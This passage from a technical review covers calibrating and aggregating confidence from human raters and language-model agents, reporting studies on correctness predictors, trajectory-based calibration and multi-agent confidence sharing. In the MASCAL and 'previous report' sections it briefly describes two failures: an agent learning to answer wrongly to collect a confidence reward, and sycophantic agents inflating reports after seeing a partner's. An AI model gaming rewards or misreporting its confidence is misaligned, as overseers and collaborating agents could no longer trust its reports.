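where Π means multiplying over all the people who rated the claim. Someone who puts 40% of true claims and 10% of false claims in the top bin multiplies the odds by 4 whenever they use that bin. Someone who puts 70% of both in the top bin multiplies the odds by 1, so their 95% has no influence. The histograms can even make use of a person who is reliably wrong, because a high rating from that person lowers the odds.

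The one-point lead over the supervised method amounts to about six test claims, and the two methods also describe people differently, so it doesn't show that labels are harmful. Two five-bin histograms have eight free numbers per person and can fit patterns that a logistic curve cannot, such as someone who is accurate at the extremes but uses 70% for everything else.

Lee and Danileiko (2014), in *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates*, explain how agreement can reveal who is accurate. They asked 145 people to answer 40 questions with percentages, such as the share of people worldwide whose native language is English. When several people give similar answers across 40 questions, they are probably drawing on a common source of information rather than agreeing by coincidence, so the best group answer should lie near theirs. People whose answers are close to the group answer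 are probably knowledgeable, while those whose answers would be close to it if stretched systematically are probably miscalibrated.

The model gave each person one parameter for calibration and one for precision, without using the true answers. The inferred precision correlated strongly with actual accuracy, while people's ratings of their own ability did not. The model improved the group's answers only slightly on the general-knowledge questions, where its average error was 12.5 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for the median of people's answers and 13.5 for the mean. On a second set of 40 questions, about football, it beat the mean and the median by a wider margin.

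### When agreement misleads

Both label-free methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, so they can fail when most raters share an error. Suppose five raters answer yes-or-no questions. Three rely on the same faulty reference book, always agree with one another and are right 60% of the time. The other two work independently and are right 80% of the time.

The three always form a majority. If EM starts from the majority vote, it estimates their accuracy at 100%. Each of the other two agrees with them on 56% of questions, when both sides are right (0.8 × 0.6) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.4), so EM rates the two best raters as barely better than chance. The group's answer is right 60% of the time but gets near-certain confidence on every question. Adding more questions does not help, because the three keep agreeing.

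An answer key would solve most of the problem. Correcting each rater individually would give the three raters log-odds of 0.41 each and the other two 1.39 each. When the two accurate raters agreed, they would outweigh the other three. The group would be right 83% of the time.

Even without shared errors, the ratings alone are not enough to determine which of two mirror-image solutions is correct. If every "true" became "false" and each person's two histograms were swapped, the ratings would be exactly as likely as before. Starting from the majority vote in effect assumes that most people do better than chance. Stinson and colleagues' crowd was good enough for this to work, even though the majority was wrong on about 30% of claims.

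Language models can be a harder case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 sentence pairs, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. Kohli attributes the shortfall to errors the models shared. On a different kind of reasoning question, the method was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the majority vote.

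### When each person has given few ratings

Stinson and colleagues' individual curves used 600 labeled ratings per person. If each person has given only one rating, no individual curve can be learned. Methods that treat everyone alike do well in that setting, and the group correction did help there. A shared curve can still remove a bias that most people have in common, and it needs only enough labels for the group as a whole.

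Real forecasting projects usually fall in between. The Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, a large American project, let volunteers choose which events to forecast. Researchers used 1,401 people's forecasts on 176 of its questions, such as whether Greece would default on its debt by a certain date. They fitted two-parameter log-odds curves, then used held-out questions to measure how much each method lowered the Brier score compared with a simple average of everyone's probabilities.

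| Order of steps | One curve for everyone | A curve for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, then average probabilities | 19.7% | 8% |
| Correct, then average log-odds | 26.7% | 28.2% |

Individual curves were much worse when the researchers averaged probabilities, and only slightly better when they averaged log-odds. Even with log-odds, the shared curve scored better on 131 of the 176 questions, so the small average advantage of individual curves came from large gains on a minority of questions. The researchers concluded that individual curves did not justify the extra complexity. One likely reason this result differs from Stinson and colleagues' is the amount of data, since some of the volunteers had answered only one question.

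These individual curves came from a hierarchical model, which assumes that people's parameters vary around a group average. The model estimates the average, the amount of variation and each person's parameters together. Someone with one forecast gets a curve close to the group's, while someone with hundreds gets a curve that mostly reflects their own record. Statisticians call this pull toward the group shrinkage.

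In the simplest case, where the correction is a single number subtracted from an agent's confidence, shrinkage works like this:

estimated overconfidence = w × (agent's own average) + (1 − w) × (group average), with w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of labeled answers from the agent, and k is the variance of a single answer's error divided by the variance of overconfidence between agents. If agents typically differ from the group average by about 7 percentage points, k is around 40. Suppose the group is overconfident by 10 points on average, and one agent by 20 points on its labeled answers. With ten answers, w is 0.2 and the estimate for that agent is 12 points. With 360 answers, w is 0.9 and the estimate is 19. Keeping the estimate close to the group average is reasonable at ten answers because the standard error of the agent's own average is then about 14 points, which is larger than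 the difference between the agent and the group.

A coordinator can also correct for bias by subgroup. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) fitted a separate bias for each level of expertise among forecasters, which needs less data than fitting a curve for each person. It also warns against assuming that any one member shares the subgroup's bias. The same caution applies to grouping language models by developer, as the two Gemini models described earlier show.

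### How sure the group should be

A group can reach the right verdict and still attach the wrong probability to it. Suppose ten people each have a corrected rating of 60% for a claim. If their evidence is independent and true and false claims are equally common, their log-odds should be added, which gives 98%. If all ten read the same article, their log-odds should be averaged, which gives 60%. Both methods call the claim true because the sum and the average of the log-odds always have the same sign.

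Stinson and colleagues found that sums were overconfident and averages underconfident. Their raters evidently had some separate knowledge, but much less than 376 independent sources would. The researchers therefore used 100 labeled claims to fit a final correction to the group's output. So even a method that identifies reliable people without labels needs some labels before its probabilities can be trusted, though it needs fewer because there is only one output to correct.

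Averaging probabilities directly has a similar defect. *Probability aggregation in time-series* cites a theorem that a linear average of well-calibrated but differing forecasts is necessarily underconfident. The usual remedy is a curve with a slope above 1, which pushes the average away from 50%. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* points out that this increases the error when the average is on the wrong side of 50%. For example, if a group gives a true claim a 40% probability, a slope of 2.5 lowers it to 27%.

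### From people to language models

The formula applies unchanged to agents that rate the same yes-or-no claims. Open questions need an extra step. If one agent answers that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1931 and another answers 1932, the coordinator has no probability from the first agent for 1932. It can have every agent rate both answers as separate claims, which takes more queries. It then has to keep the corrected probabilities from adding up to more than 100%, because the bridge cannot have opened in both years.

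Ratings are easier to collect from models than from people. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a 2026 experiment discussed below, notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more trials. A coordinator can ask every model thousands of questions, so ratings are seldom the bottleneck. Correctness labels are still expensive when a person has to check each answer, and the coordinator may need new ones when a developer updates the model.

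Models use the confidence scale more coarsely than the formula suggests. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six models could choose any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only 15 to 28 different values, and a single value dominated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence levels reported by models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. If an agent reports 95% almost every time, its record shows how often it is right at 95% but gives little information about the rest of the curve, so using only five bins may lose little detail.

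A coordinator that can see token probabilities can get finer-grained confidence scores. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averaged over all the digits that a model might have written in its stated confidence, weighted by their probabilities. The stated numbers took at most 12 different values on each dataset, while the averages took at least 630. The finer scores can help in fitting an individual calibration curve, but only if the added distinctions track correctness.

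The five models whose stated confidence Lee found to be no guide to correctness resemble the uninformative rater, except that some of them still gave useful answers. If an agent attaches 90% to every answer and is right 76% of the time, its confidence should be lowered to 76%, not to 50%. On yes-or-no claims, where it always enters either 90% or 10%, this corresponds to c = 1.9 with no bias. Its answers should still count, all with the same weight, and any differences in its confidence should be ignored.

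Recalibrating individual models does not replace combining them. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tested this with weaker language models that forecast events. In most of 16 comparison groups, the best recalibrated model still had a worse Brier score than the best combination of two models. Both were selected by their test scores, which makes both look better than they are, but the result makes sense because recalibration can only adjust what one model reports, while a second model can add information that the first lacks.

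Label-free estimation transfers less well to multi-agent systems. Stinson and colleagues could look for agreement among 376 people, while a coordinator may have three to nine agents, often trained on similar data. Assumptions about human psychology can also be wrong for language models. Lee and Danileiko's model allowed people's estimates to be too close to 50% but never too extreme, because people tend to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones. Applying that assumption unchanged to stated confidence would rule out the overconfidence that many language models show.

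For both people and models, the curve changes with conditions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models, like people, tend toward underconfidence when tasks get easier. Stinson and colleagues fitted and tested their curves on the same kind of general-knowledge claim, so their result does not show how well a person's curve would work on a different subject. Models can also fail to return a readable confidence, a problem that a rating form avoids with people. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, almost never returned a readable confidence on three of five datasets after the prompt was reworded.

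Contact with other agents can change a curve too. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practiced with predictions from an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, then worked alone again. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were cautious for such an accurate system. That group's average slope, equivalent to 1/c, rose from 0.29 to 0.55 because its members' ratings had become less extreme. Ignoring a small bias term, the old slope converts a rating of 90% to 65% and the new one to 77%, so a coordinator that kept the old correction would overcorrect.

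## Generalized Correctness Models: one trained predictor for many models

A calibration curve uses only the agent's reported confidence. A coordinator can instead train another language model to read each answer and estimate the chance that it is right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that one such predictor, trained on the combined records of eight models, beat eight predictors trained on one model each. This result is the strongest challenge to keeping a separate corrector for each agent, because it suggests that an agent's own record should be combined with the records of others.

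### Training on other models' answers

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. The models wrote out their answers in full, and another language model with access to the answer key marked each one right or wrong. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 10,000 answers from each of the eight models. Each training example names the model that answered, gives the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The probability the predictor assigns to "yes" is its estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

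A Specific Correctness Model is a predictor trained on one model's record, and a Generalized Correctness Model is one trained on several models' records. Both started from Qwen3-8B and were tested on the same roughly 3,500 questions. Accuracy in the table is the share of answers that the predictor correctly classified as right or wrong.

| Answers from | Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
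| Llama3.1-8B | Specific | 79.2% | 0.017 | 0.857 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Generalized | 82.0% | 0.023 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | Specific | 79.6% | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Gemma3-27B | Generalized | 83.6% | 0.029 | 0.865 |
| All eight, on average | Specific | 80.7% | 0.026 | 0.825 |
| All eight, on average | Generalized | 82.9% | 0.024 | 0.866 |

The generalized predictor gained 2.22 points of accuracy and 0.041 AUROC on average, and both measures improved for all eight models. A baseline that calls every answer correct would score 78.8% on Gemma3-27B's answers, because that model answered 78.8% of the questions correctly. The specific predictor beat this baseline by less than one point, and the generalized predictor beat it by almost five.

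Calibration error hardly changed on average, falling for five models and rising for three, including Llama3.1-8B. But the shared predictor's error was between 0.014 and 0.030 for every model, so a score of 70% means nearly the same thing whichever of the eight gave the answer. A single predictor therefore provided the consistency that agent-specific calibration is meant to achieve.

Part of the gain came from longer training. The shared predictor trained on eight times as many examples as each specific one, and so for eight times as many steps. When Xiao and colleagues trained the specific predictor for Llama3.1-8B until it stopped improving, its accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.2% and its AUROC to 0.894, slightly better than the shared predictor in the table. Longer training also improved the shared predictor, to 84.5% and 0.912. It was still ahead on both measures, but its AUROC advantage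 fell from 0.033 to 0.018, and its calibration error was higher than the specific predictor's (0.035 compared with 0.023).

The results were similar on other tasks. On TriviaQA, the shared predictor gained 2.1 points of accuracy and 0.031 AUROC on average, although accuracy fell by half a point for Llama3-70B. On Spider, where models turn questions into database queries, it gained 3.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.5 for Llama3.1-8B. Better ranking also lets a coordinator accept more answers. When at most 5% of accepted answers could be wrong, the shared predictor gave 30.0% more coverage (the share of questions that get an answer) than Llama3-70B's own token-based confidence, and 10.8% more than a specific predictor.

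### New models and new questions

An agent-specific curve cannot correct a new agent's confidence until someone has labeled some of its answers, but a shared predictor may not need those labels. Xiao and colleagues tested theirs on two models that were absent from its training data. For Phi-3-mini, it had a higher AUROC (0.876 versus 0.853) and a lower calibration error than a predictor trained on that model's own record. For Qwen3-32B, the shared and model-specific predictors performed about equally well.

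The shared predictor generalized less well to new questions than to new models. When trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.896, about the same as a specific predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Fitting a smooth calibration curve to its scores, using 5% of the TriviaQA data (roughly 700 labeled answers), reduced the calibration error to 0.031 and raised accuracy to match the specific predictor's 84.4%. AUROC did not change. Each of these data sets contains one model's answers, so fitting the curve was itself an agent-specific correction, applied to the predictor's score instead of the agent's stated confidence.

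Platt scaling does not always help. When the shared predictor had been trained on TriviaQA itself, its scores were already well calibrated, and the scaling raised the calibration error by 0.013 on average.

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between ranking and calibration with newer models and harder questions, some of which included images. They trained a shared predictor on 32,419 answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Its AUROC was 0.862 on new answers from those seven models and averaged 0.814 on 13 models it had never seen. For four of the unseen models, all open, the calibration error was 0.21–0.30. Isotonic regression on 100 labeled answers reduced it to 0.05–0.06. The predictor ranked these models' answers fairly well, but it needed some labels to learn how often each model was right.

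A shared predictor also needs training data from agents that resemble the new ones. When Hayes and colleagues trained a predictor only on answers from their four strongest models, its average AUROC on 11 unseen models was 0.649. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding two more of the less capable models raised it to 0.814. The unseen models included several small ones, whose mistakes probably had little in common with those of the strongest models.

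### What the predictor shares and what it reads

The three kinds of corrector differ in their inputs:

- pooled curve: f(stated confidence)
- agent-specific curves: f(stated confidence, agent)
- Generalized Correctness Model: f(question, answer, agent)

Like a pooled curve, the generalized predictor learns from every agent's record, but its input includes the agent's name, so it can treat agents differently. This resembles shrinkage, except that training determines how much weight an agent's own record gets.

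A correctness model takes the question as input, so it can also distinguish questions about obscure people's birthdays from questions about capital cities when the agent states 90% confidence for both. It can learn that answers about such birthdays are usually wrong, even if it can't predict the date any better than the agent can. If it can produce the right answer, it can compare that answer with the agent's.

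Xiao and colleagues measured how much each input contributed by withholding some of them, again for answers from Llama3.1-8B.

| What the predictor received | AUROC, specific | AUROC, generalized |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The generalized predictor did better in every row, including the first, where it estimated the agent's chance of being correct before seeing an answer. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so one model's record helps predict another's.

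The researchers also tested how much the predictor benefits from knowing the name of the model that answered. They gave it only the question and the chosen letter, because a full answer might reveal the model through its style. Removing the name from training lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, but AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor trained without names still did better than the one trained for a single model, which had an accuracy of 74.5% and an AUROC of 0.810. Most of the AUROC gain from training on many models therefore came from patterns that apply across models.

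However, this test probably understates how useful the name is to a coordinator, because it covered only one model's answers. In the example with agents A and B, the whole gain came from comparing one agent's answers with the other's. Xiao and colleagues report AUROC for one model at a time, which does not measure that gain.

Hayes and colleagues ranked answers from several models together. Removing the model's name and the benchmark's name lowered AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813, but the benchmark's name reveals how hard the questions are, so the drop cannot be attributed to the model's name alone. They also swapped answers between models while leaving the original names in place. The scores still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.705, so the predictor did not base its scores only on the model's name.

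The test set also contained 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. Within those questions, AUROC averaged 0.726. The overall figure of 0.863 is higher partly because a predictor can also raise it by telling hard questions from easy ones, which does not help a coordinator choose between two answers to the same question. Still, the highest-scoring of three models' answers was right 67.4% of the time, an improvement of 5.4% over always using the best single model.

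Neither group compared its predictor with a separate curve for each agent's stated confidence. Hayes and colleagues did apply Platt scaling to stated confidence, but its overall AUROC stayed at exactly 0.610, which suggests that they fitted one curve to all the models. Separate curves might have improved comparisons between models, but they could have done little about the ranking of each model's own answers:

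| Answers from | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of the shared predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.645 | 0.886 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.637 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.569 | 0.835 |

Isotonic regression raised the figures in the middle column to at most 0.659. After isotonic regression, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the shared predictor, 0.009 compared with 0.107. This advantage matters less because a coordinator can recalibrate the predictor's scores with a modest number of labels.

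Hayes and colleagues labeled refusals and empty responses as incorrect, so an agent can get a low score for declining to answer as well as for hallucinating.

A shared corrector can work without reading the text. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes one that receives only a model's confidence, the ranking of the possible classes and a running record of how often the model has been right. This record takes the place of the model's name as an identifier, and it can also describe an agent that is new to the system. The approach needs token probabilities and a fixed set of classes, so it suits tasks such as detecting toxic comments better than answering open questions.

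### Whether models know more about their own answers

An agent's stated confidence would deserve special weight if the agent had information about its answer that no outside model could get. Xiao and colleagues tested for this by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct.

| Answers from | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, question and answer |
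|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 80.7% |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 84.4% |

Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to subject knowledge, since Qwen answers more MMLU questions correctly (83.5% compared with 78.3%). When the predictors were given only the questions, most of that advantage disappeared and they were almost equally accurate. However, Qwen had a somewhat higher AUROC than Llama in predicting Qwen's successes (0.763 compared with 0.732), while Llama had no such advantage in predicting its own.

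Five smaller models also judged one another's answers without any training for the task. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers, but its AUROC was lower on its own answers (0.794) than on the other four models' answers (0.819 to 0.844).

A model can even be a worse judge of an answer because the answer is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as a user's, whether the answer was right or wrong. Some wrong answers got almost no confidence as a user's answer but up to 60% as the model's own.

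In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons like these can hide real self-knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states (its internal numerical representation of the question) or another model's. Across all questions, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so anything that predicted one model's success usually predicted the other's too.

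Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now predicted its success better than the best outside predictor did, closing about 5% of the gap between that predictor and a perfect one. They gave no advantage in mathematics. The effect is small, but it occurs where a coordinator most needs help, when two agents give conflicting answers to a factual question. However, a coordinator that receives only text cannot read hidden states, and the experiment does not show that a model's stated confidence reflects this extra information.

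Research on whether models can predict their own behavior, rather than whether their answers are correct, is also divided. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models made no better use of their own measured history than of another model's, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that two small models learned to predict each other's behavior as accurately as their own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behavior helped predict that behavior more than other models' explanations did.

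The main implication for a coordinator is that an agent's stated confidence is only one estimate among several. A more capable model that reads the answer, or a model that has been given the agent's record, may produce a better estimate. Xiao and colleagues also tried a version that needs no training. For each new answer from Gemma3-27B, they gave Qwen3-32B the five most similar past examples, with their labels. This raised the AUROC of its estimates from 0.725 to 0.796, still well below the trained predictor's 0.865. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit from the examples.

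### Judging an agent by its whole run

An agent that searches the web or runs code leaves more evidence than its final answer. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use that evidence in a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It reads neither the question nor the answer. It takes the probabilities of the tokens that the agent produced at every step and summarizes them in 48 numbers:

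- 19 describe how confidence changes during the run, such as the difference between the first and last steps
- 14 describe the first and last steps themselves
- 10 describe how steady confidence is within and between steps
- 5 describe the run's length and how its tokens are spread over the steps

Logistic regression combines these features x₁ to x₄₈ into a probability of success:

P(success) = expit(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)

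Platt scaling has the same form, with the log-odds of one confidence as the only feature. The simple formula suits the small amount of data, at most 500 runs per benchmark. One version also penalizes large weights in a way that sets many to zero. A language model produced the labels by comparing the agents' final answers with the answer key. It agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample.

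| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The improvement in calibration on HLE is much less impressive than it looks, because giving every run a confidence of 10% would have scored almost as well. With discrimination that weak, the method's Brier score of 0.090 implies that the agent succeeded in only about one run in ten. The gains in AUROC on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that the run contains useful information.

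The comparison on HLE also lacked a strong conventional baseline. Zhang and colleagues corrected token-based confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant. This can move a confidence score toward 50% but never past it. If an agent is right 10% of the time and all its scores start above 50%, the calibration error cannot fall below 0.40. The reported errors were 0.43 and 0.44. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it could have lowered the scores to about 10%.

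As with correctness models, ranking carried over to new tasks better than calibration. A calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had the same AUROC on HLE as one trained on HLE (0.64), but its calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031. Transfer worked better between similar tasks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, a calibrator trained on SimpleQA had a lower calibration error than one trained on HotpotQA (0.070 compared with 0.082).

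Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that often require web browsing and several tools. Its calibration error was lower than that of a calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 compared with 0.142), but its Brier score (0.245 compared with 0.233) and AUROC (0.647 compared with 0.686) were worse.

The agent's underlying model mattered as well. On SimpleQA, the method improved the confidence of agents built on each of six models, but their starting points differed. GPT-4o discriminated best before correction, yet it was less well calibrated than GPT-4.1. The two models also differed in how well a calibrator trained on SimpleQA worked elsewhere:

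| Model | ECE on MATH500 (competition mathematics) | ECE on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The calibrator worked well on mathematics and badly on HLE for GPT-4.1, but badly on mathematics and well on HLE for GPT-4o. If a coordinator had checked the transfer on only one of these agents, the result would have been misleading about the other.

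## Agents that read one another's stated confidence

A calibration curve for one agent assumes that the agent's reported confidence depends only on its own belief. This assumption fails when agents see one another's reports before giving their own, because an earlier report can shift a later one. It also fails when agents gain influence by reporting higher confidence. In both cases, an agent can report different numbers without changing its belief, so the coordinator can't correct a report without knowing what else influenced it.

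### The pull of the previous report

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, describe a biased report with two parameters:

report = ½ + c × (belief − ½) + λ × (previous report − ½)

The belief is the probability that best fits everything the agent has seen, including the previous report. The parameter c is above 1 for an overconfident agent and below 1 for an underconfident one. When λ is positive, the previous report affects the agent's report more than it should, as with a sycophantic model. The last term then raises the agent's report if the previous one was above 50% and lowers it if the previous one was below 50%, so an agent that already agreed becomes more extreme.

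With c = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, three different beliefs lead to the same report:

| Previous report | Agent's belief | Agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |

A calibration curve that uses only the agent's report has to give all three cases the same corrected value. If the cases are equally common and the beliefs are accurate, that value is 70%, which is right on average but 10 points off in two of the three cases. The curve also depends on the agent's partner. If the agent joins a team where the previous speaker nearly always reports 80%, its own report of 80% will usually reflect a belief of 60%, and the old curve will be 10 points too high.

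A coordinator that also uses the previous report can solve the formula for the belief:

belief = ½ + [(report − ½) − λ × (previous report − ½)] / c

This gives ½ + (0.30 − 0.15) / 1.5, or 60%, in the first row and ½ + (0.30 + 0.15) / 1.5, or 80%, in the last row. The coordinator can fit a function of both reports to correctness labels without having c and λ in advance. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified task, such a function recovers the belief exactly, given enough labels. If λ is zero, the agent's own report is enough.

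The proof requires that, after any given previous report, different beliefs always produce different reports. An agent that reports 95% whatever it believes violates this condition, and no correction can recover its beliefs from its reports. Using two reports also requires more labeled answers. Five bins for each report make 25 combinations, so 100 labeled answers would average four per combination. Fitting the formula requires fewer because it has only two unknowns, but it works only if the pull is roughly linear.

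An uncorrected report can also mislead the next agent about the direction of the evidence. Suppose the first agent reports 70%, and the second agent's own evidence should move this up to 75% or down to 65%. With the same c and λ as before, the second agent reports 97.5% in the first case and 82.5% in the second. Both numbers are above 70%, so an agent that takes them at face value will conclude that the new evidence supported the claim, even when it counted against it. Agents that influence one another in this way can also agree on a wrong answer, as discussed below.

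### Correcting both messages in a maze

Reporting probabilities can be worthwhile even when agents already agree on what to do. Suppose an action is right unless two switches are both off, which happens 24% of the time, and the other three combinations are equally likely. Each agent sees one switch. The first agent recommends the action whatever it sees, because the action is more likely to be right than wrong either way. The second agent learns nothing from this recommendation, so the pair is right 76% of the time. But if the first agent reports the probability that the action is right, it will report 100% when its switch is on and about 51% when its switch is off. The second agent can then work out the position of both switches and always choose correctly.

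Shi and colleagues tested this idea on mazes with 36 squares. Two agents each saw a different half of the squares. Before every move, they took turns over four rounds, sending either a single proposed move or a probability for each of the four directions. One wrong move ended the attempt.

The first tests used small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) trained for the task. Success rose over the four rounds when the models exchanged probabilities, but not consistently when they exchanged moves. Distorting the probabilities with the formula above made success fall from round to round. When the only distortion was overconfidence, a correction based on the current report recovered much of the loss, although its remaining errors accumulated over the rounds. When the distortion also included a pull toward the previous report, a correction based on both reports restored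 nearly all of the original performance. This was a favorable test because the distortion had exactly the form the theory covers.

The same method helped language models with naturally occurring biases. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging moves, and for GPT-4.1-mini only slightly better. Shi and colleagues then fitted a small neural network for each round, using the current report, the corrected previous report and the right moves from 100 mazes. Each agent received the other's corrected probabilities. On 30 new mazes, this at least doubled each model's average success rate after four rounds.

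Some of this gain came from the layout of the mazes. The start was at the top left and the exit at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any report favoring up or left with 50% for down and 50% for right. This rule did about as well as the learned correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5 after several rounds. The experiments also did not test a correction based on the current report alone, so they do not show how much the previous report contributed for real language models.

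Sending more text did not work as well as sending better probabilities. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes when they received the other agent's full response, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole map.

### Training agents to report confidence and use it

A coordinator with access to the models' weights can train them to report better-calibrated confidence. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MASCAL. An upstream agent answers a question or part of one, then passes its answer, supporting text and confidence to a downstream agent, which gives the final answer and its own confidence. All the agents started as copies of Qwen3-8B.

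MASCAL does not ask for a percentage. After answering, the agent writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and the program compares the scores z that the model gives to two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low:

confidence = expit(z_high − z_low)

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each question and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn above-average rewards. There are two rewards, both of which also require the right output format:

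- accuracy reward = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one
- confidence reward = 1 − (outcome − confidence)², which is 1 minus the answer's Brier score

A wrong answer with 0% confidence earns the full confidence reward, so an agent could learn to answer incorrectly to earn it. MASCAL avoids this by applying the accuracy reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the analysis that follows. A third training signal adjusts the confidence directly toward the correctness label.

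Fan and colleagues trained the upstream agent first and then kept it fixed while they trained the downstream agent on its reports. No formula tells the downstream agent how much to trust a given confidence. Instead, training puts extra weight on the places where the confidence affected what the agent wrote. For each token, the program compares its probability p with the upstream confidence visible and its probability p₀ with the confidence hidden:

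s = tanh |ln(p / p₀)|

token weight = 1 + 0.5 × (s − average s)

If seeing the confidence raises a token's probability from 20% to 60%, s is 0.8. If the average s is 0.1, that token gets a weight of 1.35, while a token unaffected by the confidence gets 0.95. When a decision to search again after a doubtful report leads to a right answer, it therefore has a stronger effect on training.

The tests covered three arrangements. In the first, a handoff, the upstream agent answered part of a question that required several facts from Wikipedia, and the downstream agent finished it. In the second, two upstream agents reported on the same part. In the third, the downstream agent reviewed a complete answer to a logic or mathematics problem. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers, and each row from the third onward adds one component.

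| System | Handoff | Two reports | Logic review | Mathematics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained for accuracy | 50.5% | 50.5% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Team, trained for accuracy | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| Calibration training added | 53.3% | 56.2% | 73.9% | 76.0% |
| Upstream confidence passed on | 55.5% | 57.3% | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Token weights added (full MASCAL) | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |

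In the handoff, a team trained only for accuracy did worse than one agent working alone. MASCAL raised the team's accuracy by 11.5 points, but half of that gain came from calibration training, before the agents shared any confidence scores. In the logic task, nearly all of the gain came from the token weights, so showing the downstream agent a good confidence score contributed almost nothing.

Fan and colleagues also hid the upstream confidence from the finished system, which lowered handoff accuracy from 59.0% to 50.0%. This 9-point drop overstates the signal's value, since a team that had never received it scored 53.3%. Part of the drop must come from removing an input that the agent had learned to use. When reviewing mathematics, the downstream agent could check the solution itself, and hiding the confidence lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, while replacing it with random numbers lowered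 accuracy by 5.6 points.

Sharing badly trained confidence can make a team less accurate than sharing none. In the arrangement with two reports, accuracy fell to 51.8% when the downstream agent was trained without the direct calibration signal, compared with 54.8% for the team that passed on no confidence. A version whose agents wrote their confidence as a number scored 50.0% in the handoff. On logic problems, the upstream agent's written confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

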